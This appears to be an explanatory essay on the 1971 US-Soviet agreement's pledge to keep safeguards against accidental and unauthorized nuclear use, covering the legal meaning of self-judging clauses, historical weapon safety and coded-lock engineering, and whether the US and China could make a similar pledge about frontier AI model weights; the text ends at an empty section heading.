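# Unilateral safeguards against accidental and unauthorized nuclear use, and whether states could make similar pledges about AI

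## What did the two governments promise in 1971?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington on 30 September 1971. It has nine short articles. In Article 1, each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and each would decide for itself what that required. Neither gained any right to inspect the other. Whether the United States and China could exchange a similar promise about their most capable AI systems depends a good deal on what the Article 1 pledge amounted to.

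The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations over long-range nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union had begun in 1969. The U.S. Department of State, in its edition of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), traced it to both delegations' worry that a malfunction, a human failure, a misread incident or an unauthorized act might set off a nuclear disaster despite elaborate precautions. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the "Hot Line", the direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Both groups had drafts by the summer of 1971, while the main missile negotiations continued.

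President Nixon authorized the American delegation to conclude an executive agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT", according to a White House memorandum of 4 August, the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971). An executive agreement binds the United States internationally but does not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Nixon insisted on consulting allies and Congress before signing. The two governments signed the agreement eight weeks after the memorandum, together with a separate agreement on the Hot Line, and neither agreement limited any weapons.

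### The wording of Article 1

Article 1 is a single sentence. It concerns each government's "existing organizational and technical arrangements" for preventing accidental or unauthorized use of any nuclear weapon "under its control", and each government promises "to maintain and to improve" those arrangements "as it deems necessary". Most of these phrases widen or narrow the promise.

The phrase "as it deems necessary" could apply to both verbs in "to maintain and to improve" or only to "improve". If it applies only to "improve", each side had to maintain its safeguards unconditionally and had discretion only over improving them. If it applies to both, a government could also retire a safeguard it no longer thought necessary. The official American summary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, supports the looser reading, describing a pledge to take the measures "each considers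 necessary to maintain and improve" the safeguards. The stricter reading is still possible, and it would require each side to keep at least the safeguards it had in place on the day it signed.

"Existing" ties the duty to the safeguards each side already had, not to a common model that both would adopt. For the United States, the word had a definite meaning. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Pentagon's four standards for judging the safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons date from 1960 and had not changed in substance until that reissue. But the 1971 agreement has no annex listing either government's arrangements, so neither government could have learned from the text which safeguards the other had promised to keep.

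"Organizational and technical arrangements" covers people and procedures as well as hardware. Custody rules are organizational, and coded locks are technical. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for American warheads, still pairs the two, requiring administrative controls such as personnel checks alongside design measures such as physical security. A government that bought better locks but let its staff vetting collapse would have trouble claiming that it had kept the whole promise.

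The phrase "under its control" ties the duty to control rather than to ownership or territory. The duty would cover American warheads under American guard on an ally's soil, but not British or French warheads. It is less clear whether it would cover a stolen warhead, since the thief now holds it. Article 2, on notification, refers instead to "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved", which would more easily cover a missing weapon.

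Article 1 sets no standard that safeguards must meet and no deadline for improving them. Neither side has to report on its arrangements, and neither may inspect the other's. The agreement does not define "accidental" or "unauthorized" and names no court or arbitrator. The nearest thing to follow-up is Article 7, under which the parties consult about implementation "as mutually agreed", so a meeting about safeguards would need both sides' consent. A government that honestly judged its existing arrangements sufficient could therefore comply for years without changing anything.

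The other articles concern the two governments' dealings with each other. Under Articles 2 to 5, each must notify the other immediately of nuclear incidents, unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will cross its borders in the other's direction, and act during unexplained incidents in ways that limit misunderstanding. Articles 6 to 9 cover use of the Hot Line, consultation, the agreement's unlimited duration and its entry into force on signature. The Russia Matters catalogue *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the agreement as still in force in January 2020.

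This difference affects how well each government could check the other's compliance. If Moscow had launched a missile toward the United States without the notice that Article 4 requires, American sensors would have had a fair chance of detecting it. The outward duties could also be handled through dedicated institutions. When the two governments set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, they agreed in a protocol to send the Article 4 notices through them. Only Article 1 concerns what each government does day to day within its own forces, which the other cannot observe.

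### Accidental use and unauthorized use

An accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody intended. For example, the crew of a bomber in trouble might drop its bombs to save the aircraft, and one might cause a nuclear explosion when it hits the ground. An unauthorized use is deliberate, but the person responsible has no authority to order it. The clearest example is a launch by a missile crew without an order, but use by a thief, a rogue commander or an insider with access to a storage site would also count.

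American rules treat accidental and unauthorized use separately. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) contains four standards. One is to stop weapons in accidents, including jettisoned ones, from producing a nuclear yield, and another is to prevent inadvertent arming or launch. A third is to prevent deliberate arming, launching or release except to carry out emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority". The fourth covers physical security. The separation is practical because a safeguard against one risk may do little against the other. For example, engineering that keeps a bomb inert in a fire does little to stop a trained officer who wants to detonate it.

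Measures against unauthorized use must also not hinder authorized use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Pentagon safety manual, describes "use control" as the measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. How much delay a commander will tolerate in a crisis is a military judgement, which helps explain why neither government would have wanted the other to make it.

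A launch that a head of government orders in response to a false warning of attack fits neither definition, because it is intentional and the person ordering it has the authority to do so. People commonly call this accidental war, and the White House memorandum used that phrase for the whole agreement, but on the ordinary meaning of the words Article 1 does not cover it. The articles on warning systems and unexplained incidents do, by getting the two governments to talk before anyone acts. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a framework from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes four pathways to nuclear use: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental. Article 1 bears only on the last two, and not on a government's decision to use the weapons under its own doctrine or in a worsening war.

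### A duty that each side defines for itself

The words "as it deems necessary" make Article 1 a self-judging clause, meaning here that each party decides for itself what its duty requires. Most clauses that lawyers call self-judging instead let a state decide when it may depart from a fixed obligation. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, define them as provisions by which a state keeps the right to escape an international obligation based on its own view of the circumstances. For instance, a trade treaty may fix the tariffs a country can charge but let it depart from them when it considers this necessary for its security.

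Article 1 requires each party to improve its safeguards as much as it thinks necessary. This is weaker than the usual arrangement because it sets no fixed duty that the other side can invoke. It is arguably firmer in another respect, since a party cannot use its discretion to escape the article altogether. It still has to decide what is necessary and act on that decision.

The word "deems" in Article 1 lets each government judge for itself which improvements are necessary. *Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) traces how judges have treated such wording, starting with Nicaragua's case against the United States before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The United States relied on a 1956 friendship treaty with an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In 1986 the Court ruled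 that it could examine for itself whether the American measures were necessary, because the treaty did not say "considers necessary", as the main world trade agreement does. Eichberger concludes that judges now presume a state cannot judge for itself unless the text explicitly says so, however sensitive the subject. Article 1 does say so, because "deems" means the same as "considers". If the negotiators had promised "all necessary improvements", an outsider could in principle have measured whether each government was complying.

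Even under an explicit clause, a state is still accountable, because Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. The convention took effect only in 1980, but it wrote down a rule that international judges had applied to treaty powers since at least the 1920s.

In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the Court considered what good faith requires when a state has reserved a decision to itself. Djibouti had asked France for the file of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French national. A 1986 treaty let either state refuse such a request if it considered that granting it was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The Court accepted that France had "a very considerable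 discretion" but held that its exercise was "still subject to the obligation of good faith". It applied that obligation by checking whether the judge's reasons were of a kind the treaty permitted. It found that they were, and France won on that point.

France lost on a lesser point. A separate article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the French ambassador's letter to Djibouti gave none. The Court added that citing the security exception alone would not have been enough, and that France owed a brief explanation, partly because explaining a refusal allows a state to show its good faith.

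One of the judges, Keith (2008), thought his colleagues had treated France too leniently. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, he argued that a state must use such a power for its intended purpose, without improper aims or irrelevant considerations. The French judge had withheld 35 volumes because of 25 documents, about 50 pages in all, and had not explained why the rest could not go to Djibouti. Keith asked whether France had used its discretion with proper regard to the treaty's aim of mutual help, and said he was not questioning its assessment of the danger to its interests.

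Under either approach, a government would violate the 1971 agreement if it removed safeguards to save money without considering the danger, but not if it reviewed its safeguards and wrongly concluded that they were good enough. The cases between these two are difficult, and the lack of any duty to give reasons is a serious problem in them. Djibouti could at least insist on an explanation, but Article 1 gave neither Washington nor Moscow that right, so each had to judge the other's good faith from whatever it happened to know.

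A court was also unlikely to help. Schill and Briese argue that self-judging clauses generally affect only how closely a court reviews a state's decision, not whether it has jurisdiction, but the 1971 agreement gives no court jurisdiction in the first place. In 1960, as it dropped a claim against Bulgaria, the American government told the International Court of Justice that no tribunal could review a state's determination under a self-judging reservation, not even an arbitrary one. The same government is unlikely to have expected foreign judges to assess its nuclear safeguards eleven years later. The promise was legally binding, but only the other party could complain of a breach.

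### Frontier models and model weights

A comparable promise about AI might make sense for frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. A developer trains one by passing a vast quantity of text and other data through a large network and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its output. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. The weights therefore need guarding much as a warhead does, although a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

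Both dangers addressed in 1971 have counterparts in AI. An accidental use would be a harmful action by an AI system that no one responsible for the system intended. An unauthorized use would be deliberate use by someone without the authority to order it, such as an outsider who has stolen the weights or an employee who runs the model for private ends. The United States and China could each pledge to maintain and improve, as it deems necessary, its own safeguards against both.

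A similar pledge about AI would be easy to draft, because each government would decide for itself what the duty required, and neither would have to disclose anything or agree with the other on a standard. The phrase "under its control" fits AI badly, however. In 1971 it referred to weapons held by two governments. Private companies build and hold most frontier models, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a government that made the promise would first have to decide which models it controls.

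## How are nuclear weapons guarded against accident and unauthorized use?

Governments that own nuclear weapons have two conflicting requirements for them. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, calls these requirements "Always/Never": the weapons must always work if the president authorizes their use, and must never work otherwise. Nearly all the safeguards covered in Article 1 make a weapon less likely to work without authorization, but most also make it slightly less certain to work when its use is authorized.

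Safeguards against accidental detonation can also make a bomb less reliable. Suppose a bomb fires only when a switch closes. The switch sticks open one time in a thousand when the crew wants it closed, and one accident in a thousand closes it by mistake. If the designer adds a second, independent switch in parallel, so that either can complete the circuit, the bomb is a dud only one time in a million, but an accident is twice as likely to set it off. If the designer instead puts the second switch in series, so that both must close, an accident completes the circuit only one time in a million, but the bomb is a dud about twice in a thousand attempts.

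Early American designers worried mostly about "always", meaning that a weapon should work whenever it was used. In the 1940s the United States had enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, for only a few bombs. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired Sandia engineer, Los Alamos designers aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. They duplicated parts to meet that goal, because some were as ordinary as spring-driven timers from household ovens. When fissile material became plentiful in the 1950s, a committee relaxed the goal to one failure in a hundred.

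Meeting the "never" requirement took little engineering in those years because crews kept the capsule of fissile material outside the bomb and inserted it only on the way to a target. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the capsules, so an officer who wanted to set off a bomb without orders would first have had to get a capsule from a civilian. Stevens describes this control as absolute, except against deliberate human misuse.

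That arrangement began to disappear in 1957 with "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the fissile material permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and needed less fissile material. They also suited missiles because, as Wolfgang notes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012), nobody can realistically insert a capsule into a warhead during a missile's flight. Safety now depended on how unlikely designers could make an accidental detonation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor" in 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). But a Sandia study the next year described safety as "a matter of playing percentages" and said that useful weapons could not be perfectly safe.

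### Devices against accident

In most nuclear weapons, detonators all around the explosive shell fire at the same instant, so that the explosion squeezes the core evenly until it goes critical. In an accident, a fire or a hard impact is likely to set off the explosive at one spot. computer.rip's *nuclear safety* (2023) describes a weapon as one-point safe if a detonation at any single point in the shell will never produce a nuclear yield, because the forces on the core are unbalanced. In practice, engineers use a numerical threshold, which Stevens gives as one chance in a million, per accident, of a nuclear contribution larger than four pounds of TNT. This threshold assumes that the explosive will start to detonate at only one point, because weapon designers agreed that two simultaneous starting points were too unlikely to count.

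One-point safety does not prevent the chemical explosion, which can scatter plutonium over the surrounding area. This happened in 1966 at Palomares in Spain and in 1968 near Thule in Greenland, after crashes of American bombers carrying four weapons each. Designers responded with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact. It also releases less energy per kilogram, so a warhead needs more of it, and the extra weight reduces a missile's range or payload.

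An environmental sensing device is a switch in the firing circuit that stays open until it registers the conditions of a weapon's flight to its target. A missile warhead, for example, goes through strong acceleration, free fall and then deceleration, a sequence that doesn't occur in transport or storage. In 1959 Sandia began a crash program to fit these switches to the warheads going to Europe. Stevens, who coordinated it, recalls that some of the laboratory's own weapon teams resented the order and disliked having to explain to the military why a safety change was necessary. The nickname "goof-proofers" added to the friction, and one Air Force contact reportedly replied that the service employed no goof-offs. The engineers also had a serious concern, because a sensor that failed to register a real launch would make the warhead a dud.

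### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. The aircraft was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air in case of a Soviet attack. Each bomb had a yield of almost four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs the sequence from a 1987 Sandia review. A pin in each bomb kept its arming system inactive. The pin came out only when pulled sideways, which the crew could do from the cockpit with a lanyard, so an ordinary fall should have left it in place. But as the aircraft came apart, the twisting bomb bay pulled the pin from one bomb. As that bomb dropped out of the bay, it drew out a cable and started a generator that gave it internal power. Pressure switches closed as it lost height, the parachute opened,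 a timer ran and the batteries switched on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The signal went no further because one switch was still open. The crew controlled this "ready-safe" switch from the cockpit with a 28-volt signal, which nobody had sent. If the switch had closed, one-point safety would not have helped, because the detonators would have fired together, as designed for war. The environmental sensors did not help either, because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through nearly the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

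The parachute of the other bomb did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on Sandia's 1961 investigation, the impact turned the drum of the bomb's ready-safe switch to "armed" but, by luck, also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. Sandia's 1987 review reports that the bomb's chemical explosive went off, but Wolfgang's account, also from Sandia, reports that it did not.

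Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reviewed the accident in 1969 in a document that the Press Herald summarizes. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air, and the breakup defeated two others. That left what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted in KVPR 2013). The switch worked, but according to a Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently in about thirty other incidents. Nobody can calculate a probability from that number without knowing how often crews handled such switches without trouble, but it is far too many for a last line of defense.

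Two years before the crash, General Thomas Power, who ran the bomber force as head of Strategic Air Command, complained about the lanyards. He wanted "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time", and thought other arrangements would serve operations better. A program to remove the lanyards was already under way when the bomber crashed. Removing them was good for both readiness and safety, so the two demands do not always conflict.

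### The 1968 criteria

After Thule, the Pentagon set numerical limits on accidental detonation. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's channel to the Atomic Energy Commission, sent them in a letter of 14 March 1968. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the wording. The limits concern a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components, before the weapon has received the "pre-arm" signal that begins its use:

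- In normal environments, meaning the expected conditions of storage and operation, the probability may not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, meaning conditions such as a fire or crash in which nobody expects the weapon to keep its full reliability, it may not exceed one in a million per weapon for each exposure or accident.

After the pre-arm signal, a separate limit of one in a thousand applied to the chance of a detonation that would endanger the aircraft delivering the bomb. According to Stevens, earlier requirements for sealed-pit weapons ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, much looser than the later limits for the period before the signal.

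If 10,000 weapons each just meet the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that any of them ever detonates in normal conditions is 10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000. Wolfgang gives a weapon's lifetime as up to 30 years or more. Spread over 30 years, the risk for the entire stockpile is about one in three million a year. With a lifetime of only ten years, it would be one in a million a year. That matches the National Security Archive, which summarizes the new standard as an annual risk no greater than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more.

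Each weapon involved in a crash or fire is allowed a risk of up to one in a million, as much as 10,000 weapons in ordinary storage are allowed over three years. The Pentagon lists 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980, about one a year, and several involved more than one weapon. For a stockpile with that record, accidents would have accounted for most of the permitted risk. Preventing accidents was therefore at least as valuable as building safer weapons. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, which removed the circumstances that had produced the worst accidents.

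These figures are limits that designers have to meet, not accident rates. They cover only component malfunctions, so they leave out deliberate acts and mistaken commands. No one can confirm a probability of one in a million by experiment, because Wolfgang estimates that doing so would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, far more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Sandia's engineers instead build two independent safety systems, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand, and multiply the two probabilities. This is valid only if the same accident cannot defeat both systems, and at Goldsboro the breakup of a single aircraft disabled two safety mechanisms at once. When Sandia reviewed the older weapons in the mid-1970s, it could not calculate how unsafe some of them were in abnormal conditions.

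### Strong links and weak links

In response to Goldsboro and the later crashes, Sandia engineers developed a design approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety from 1968. It starts by enclosing the parts that fire the weapon in what the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) calls an "exclusion zone", a barrier that keeps electrical energy away from the detonation system. Electricity can get in only through strong links, switches tough enough to stay open through fire, impact and electrical faults.

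A strong link closes only on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Wolfgang gives 440-volt three-phase current as an example of a bad choice, because ordinary commercial power lines carry it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the modern choice, a pattern of 24 bits. A random string of 24 bits has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching a given pattern, and the device locks up after a single wrong bit, so a damaged circuit that keeps sending noise has only one chance to match it. Accidents can also produce regular pulses, so the designers had to choose a pattern that resembles neither random noise nor a repeating signal. Because the pattern is not secret, it protects against broken wires but not against people.

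A strong link eventually fails in a hot enough fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that heat destroys early. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. Engineers call the question of which link will fail first the thermal race.

Suppose a truck carrying such a weapon crashes and brings down a power line, which touches the weapon. The crash also destroys the weapon's ordinary internal safety switch. The weak link is intact, so the weapon could in principle still fire. But the current from the power line is not the signal that either strong link needs, so both stay open. Each strong link has at most one chance in a thousand of failing, so the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, which meets Walske's limit.

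In a fuel fire, the strong links keep electricity out for the first few minutes. As the temperature rises, the weak link melts, and the weapon can no longer detonate even if electricity reaches it. The strong links may fail later, but by then the weapon is disabled. The danger would be a fire that destroyed the strong links but left the weak one intact, and designers must show for each weapon that this will not happen. This design also gives some protection in accidents that nobody has foreseen. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

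The requirement that a weapon always work when ordered can still take priority over these devices. Stevens describes how the Air Force put a new bomb, the B61-5, on aging F-4 fighters that stood on alert in Europe. The F-4 could not send the strong link its signal in flight, so either the loading crew had to send it on the ground or someone had to turn a switch on the bomb's case that bypassed the safety device altogether. The Air Force chose the bypass. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for an American campaign group, accepted that the weapons the United States then planned to keep had full protection against accidental nuclear explosion, but argued that some risk would always remain, especially of scattered plutonium.

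### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock meant to stop people who know how to operate a nuclear weapon from using it without authority.

The permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, began as a safety device. Some weapons have environmental sensors that prevent arming until they detect the conditions of flight. Sandia's engineers could not use these sensors on nuclear demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place and leave on the ground. One of the engineers, Don Wilkes, had developed a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside, which took the place of the flight conditions. In December 1960 members of Congress toured American nuclear bases in Europe and came back alarmed. They had seen allied aircraft on runways with American bombs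 aboard and allied pilots in the cockpit, and in at least one case the only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, saw that Sandia's switch could keep a weapon locked until Washington released the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons supporting NATO.

The military resisted the locks. Bellovin attributes this to resentment at the suggestion that American officers needed them, and to a fear that they would make the weapons less reliable. According to Stevens, the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive". Bellovin thinks the generals came to accept the locks because a locked weapon is safer to station near the front line, where an enemy might capture it.

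The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified list, calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements" to administrative controls. Its catalog date is probably too early, since it credits the locks to the Department of Energy, founded in 1977. Published descriptions give these main types:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews plug in a portable box to enter the code |
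| Category B | Four digits | Version for bombs; crews can enter the code from the cockpit, and later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | Six digits | Limits wrong tries |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | One code can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code |

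Some weapons had only a mechanical combination lock, which could have its code split so that two people each knew half.

The main weakness of the early types was that a thief who opened the weapon could try to wire around the lock, however long the code was. Bellovin judges that this was possible though difficult, and notes that some early locks carried false markings to confuse anyone without the manual. Designers then buried the lock deeper in the weapon and surrounded it with a protective skin. In Category D and F weapons, tampering or too many wrong codes makes the weapon unusable until a factory rebuilds it. Bellovin concludes from public documents that nobody can bypass the latest type, but the details remain secret.

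Limiting the number of tries makes a lock's code much harder to guess. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief allowed five different guesses (an example, not the actual limit on any weapon) would have a one in 200,000 chance of opening the lock. With no limit, a thief entering one guess every ten seconds could try every code in about 116 days, and on average would succeed in half that time. A four-digit code would last no more than 28 hours. Allowing several valid codes adds flexibility but slightly weakens this protection. The State Department's list describes Category D locks with six valid codes, any of which allows arming, so five guesses would have a 30 in a million chance of success.

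The limit on tries can also lock out the legitimate crew. Suppose a tired crew mistypes a correct code one time in ten. It would then make five mistakes in a row only once in 100,000 times, which is a tolerable risk. But if headquarters has sent the wrong code, or the crew has copied it down wrongly, all five tries will fail and the weapon will disable itself when the president wants to use it.

The safety devices and the PAL also have conflicting timing requirements. Both are switches in the weapon's arming circuits that normally stay open. The safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while the PAL should close soon after authorization arrives so that the weapon is ready to use. Sandia therefore insisted on keeping the two separate, both in hardware and within its own organization.

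How well a lock protects a weapon also depends on how people manage its codes. Bellovin reports that the launch code for American land-based missiles was 00000000 in the 1970s, though the Air Force has denied this. If the report is right, the lock gave the missiles very little protection.

### People, custody and orders

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to act on one alone. Under American practice, each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is older than the electronic locks. According to computer.rip, the vaults that held the early fissile capsules had mechanical locks that enforced a two-person policy.

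The two-person rule reduces risk in much the same way as two strong links. If one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon given the chance, both members of a random pair would be willing to do so one time in a million. As with strong links, this calculation depends on the two being independent. Two people who work together for months can become friends, share a grievance or face the same threat, and a senior officer may be able to intimidate a junior partner. The rule also reduces readiness somewhat, since one person's illness or refusal can stop a legitimate launch.

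Screening is meant to lower the chance that either person is dangerous. The American armed forces have run a Personnel Reliability Program since the 1960s. Before people work with nuclear weapons, the program examines their medical and psychological history, finances, alcohol and drug use, and work record. Monitoring continues while they hold the job, and supervisors can suspend anyone whose behavior worries them. The program depends heavily on what people admit and what colleagues report, and someone who expects a visit to a psychiatrist to end their career has a reason to hide it. Screening also offers the least protection against people at the top. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Power at Strategic Air Command and used to worry that Power was not stable, at a time when Power could have launched the force without any code.

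Under separate custody, one group holds the weapon and another holds the means of using it. The most complete American example was the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the nuclear capsules, which became impossible with sealed weapons because their nuclear material was built in. A version survived in Europe, where American troops kept custody of the warheads assigned to allied missiles and aircraft.

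The last arrangement covers who can order nuclear use and how officers verify the order. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* explains that the president alone has this authority but may delegate it to subordinate officers almost without limit, and that any delegation would be highly classified. The president carries a card with codes that prove who is giving the order. These codes do not unlock the weapons, which need PAL codes. An officer who receives an order checks it against codes already in hand, so an impostor's message fails even if it arrives on the right channel.

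The tension between "always" and "never" is sharpest in deciding who can authorize a launch. If only the president can, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president first. If several generals can too, killing the president would not prevent retaliation, but any of those generals could start a nuclear war. The length of the launch code also involves a tradeoff between security and speed. Bellovin puts the speed of the radio link to deeply submerged submarines at about one bit a minute, so a six-digit code alone, about 20 bits, would take about 20 minutes to arrive.

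### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union relied on the same kinds of organizational control, but much more heavily and for longer. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a system that was centralized from the start. In the first decade, the nuclear industry rather than the military stored the weapons as components and assembled them. In 1958 the 12th Main Directorate, a special branch of the Ministry of Defense, took over this work and kept the warheads in its own storage sites, away from the units that would fire them. Early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads.

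If Moscow had ordered nuclear use, the directorate's personnel would have taken warheads out of storage, brought them to an agreed point and fitted them to the missiles or aircraft. The order would have carried authorization codes, which the units would have checked against codes the General Staff (the central military command) had distributed in advance. Bellovin adds that control was split among the military, the KGB (the security service) and a political officer, so a rogue commander would have needed the cooperation of people who reported to someone else.

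The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested this arrangement several thousand miles from Moscow, as Kramer (1995) shows in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*. The Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliev, had missiles with the warheads stored separately. That summer the defense minister had considered letting Pliev use tactical missiles against an American invasion if contact with Moscow failed. The minister had a written order prepared but never signed it. During the crisis he cabled Pliev twice, forbidding any nuclear use without Moscow's explicit authorization. On 26 October Pliev asked for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests.

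The weapons had no technical locks, so preventing unauthorized use depended on procedures and people. The colonel in charge of the warhead store later said that the missile officers needed orders through their own chain of command, that the warhead officers needed separate codes, and that no warhead left storage. Another Soviet general claimed in 1994 that Pliev had ordered some out, but he offered no evidence and later told Kramer that it was not certain. The procedures appear to have worked, but Kramer argues that the crisis convinced Soviet leaders they were not enough. He dates the first electronic locks on strategic missiles to the second half of the 1960s and those on tactical weapons to the early or mid-1970s. Podvig says only that blocking devices came "much later" than the codes. Kramer's dates are probably approximate, because the most important documents were still closed in Moscow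 and he worked largely from Eastern European archives.

Technical controls became more important as warheads were kept on missiles ready to launch instead of in separate storage. When the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos in the later 1960s, it fitted their warheads in advance and handed the armed missiles to the crews. Unlike the American system, the Soviet command system that grew out of the strategic reviews of those years was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order in peacetime. The political and military leadership would first have had to send a "preliminary command" to activate the communication links that carried launch orders. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone, whereas the American president could.

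The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, a criterion as hard to verify as Walske's. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the missile forces. All but one recognized it as a mistake, and a single division raised its alert level. Because this was an alert and not a launch order, the incident is weak evidence about the final safeguards, but it shows that the crews did not obey every signal they received.

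The two countries had therefore accepted different risks. American bombers flew with sealed weapons aboard, and American engineers spent decades making those weapons safer. Soviet bombers, as far as anyone knows, never took off with nuclear weapons except for tests, so they could not have had an accident like the one at Goldsboro. Podvig considers this practice the most important influence on the Soviet accident record. Submarines were the exception, because their crews held the weapons at sea. The Soviet Union lost three submarines with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. It was also less able to strike at short notice, because its strategy assumed that a crisis would leave time to prepare.

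In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told officials that the Soviets were probably spending less than the United States on preventing accidental launches. He may well have been right, but spending on devices was a poor measure of safety for a country that kept most of its warheads in storage. The two governments promised in Article 1 to maintain their arrangements, which combined organizational and technical measures in quite different ways. A common standard based on American locks would have missed most of what the Soviet Union relied on, while one based on Soviet custody would have required the United States to take its weapons off alert.

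## Did the pledge change what either side did?

Many of the safeguards that Article 1 covered predated the agreement. By September 1971 the United States had ended airborne alert, adopted Walske's numerical limits, put coded locks on some of its weapons in Europe and begun the research that led to strong and weak links. The Soviet Union already kept many of its warheads in separate storage. Both governments improved their safeguards afterwards, but officials gave reasons other than the pledge for doing so.

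On their own, the dates of American nuclear weapon accidents are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed behavior. From the end of airborne alert in 1968 to 1990, no accident with an American weapon dispersed plutonium or produced a nuclear yield, but that period began three years before the two governments signed.

### Locks on the weapons in Europe

In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. According to Bellovin's Columbia University web page on permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, the American defense secretary then learned that many short-range weapons had no such lock and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. The Pentagon took two more years to finish installing the locks. Washington would have had reason to do this even without a promise to Moscow.

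In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, the simplest kind. Before the lock program began, the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended these locks in a paper since published by the National Security Archive, but only as an interim measure for bombs that could not easily take electromechanical locks. The interim measure lasted about twenty years, but it did not clearly violate Article 1, because a mechanical lock was an existing arrangement and the United States could decide for itself when a better one was necessary.

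### The Minuteman launch code

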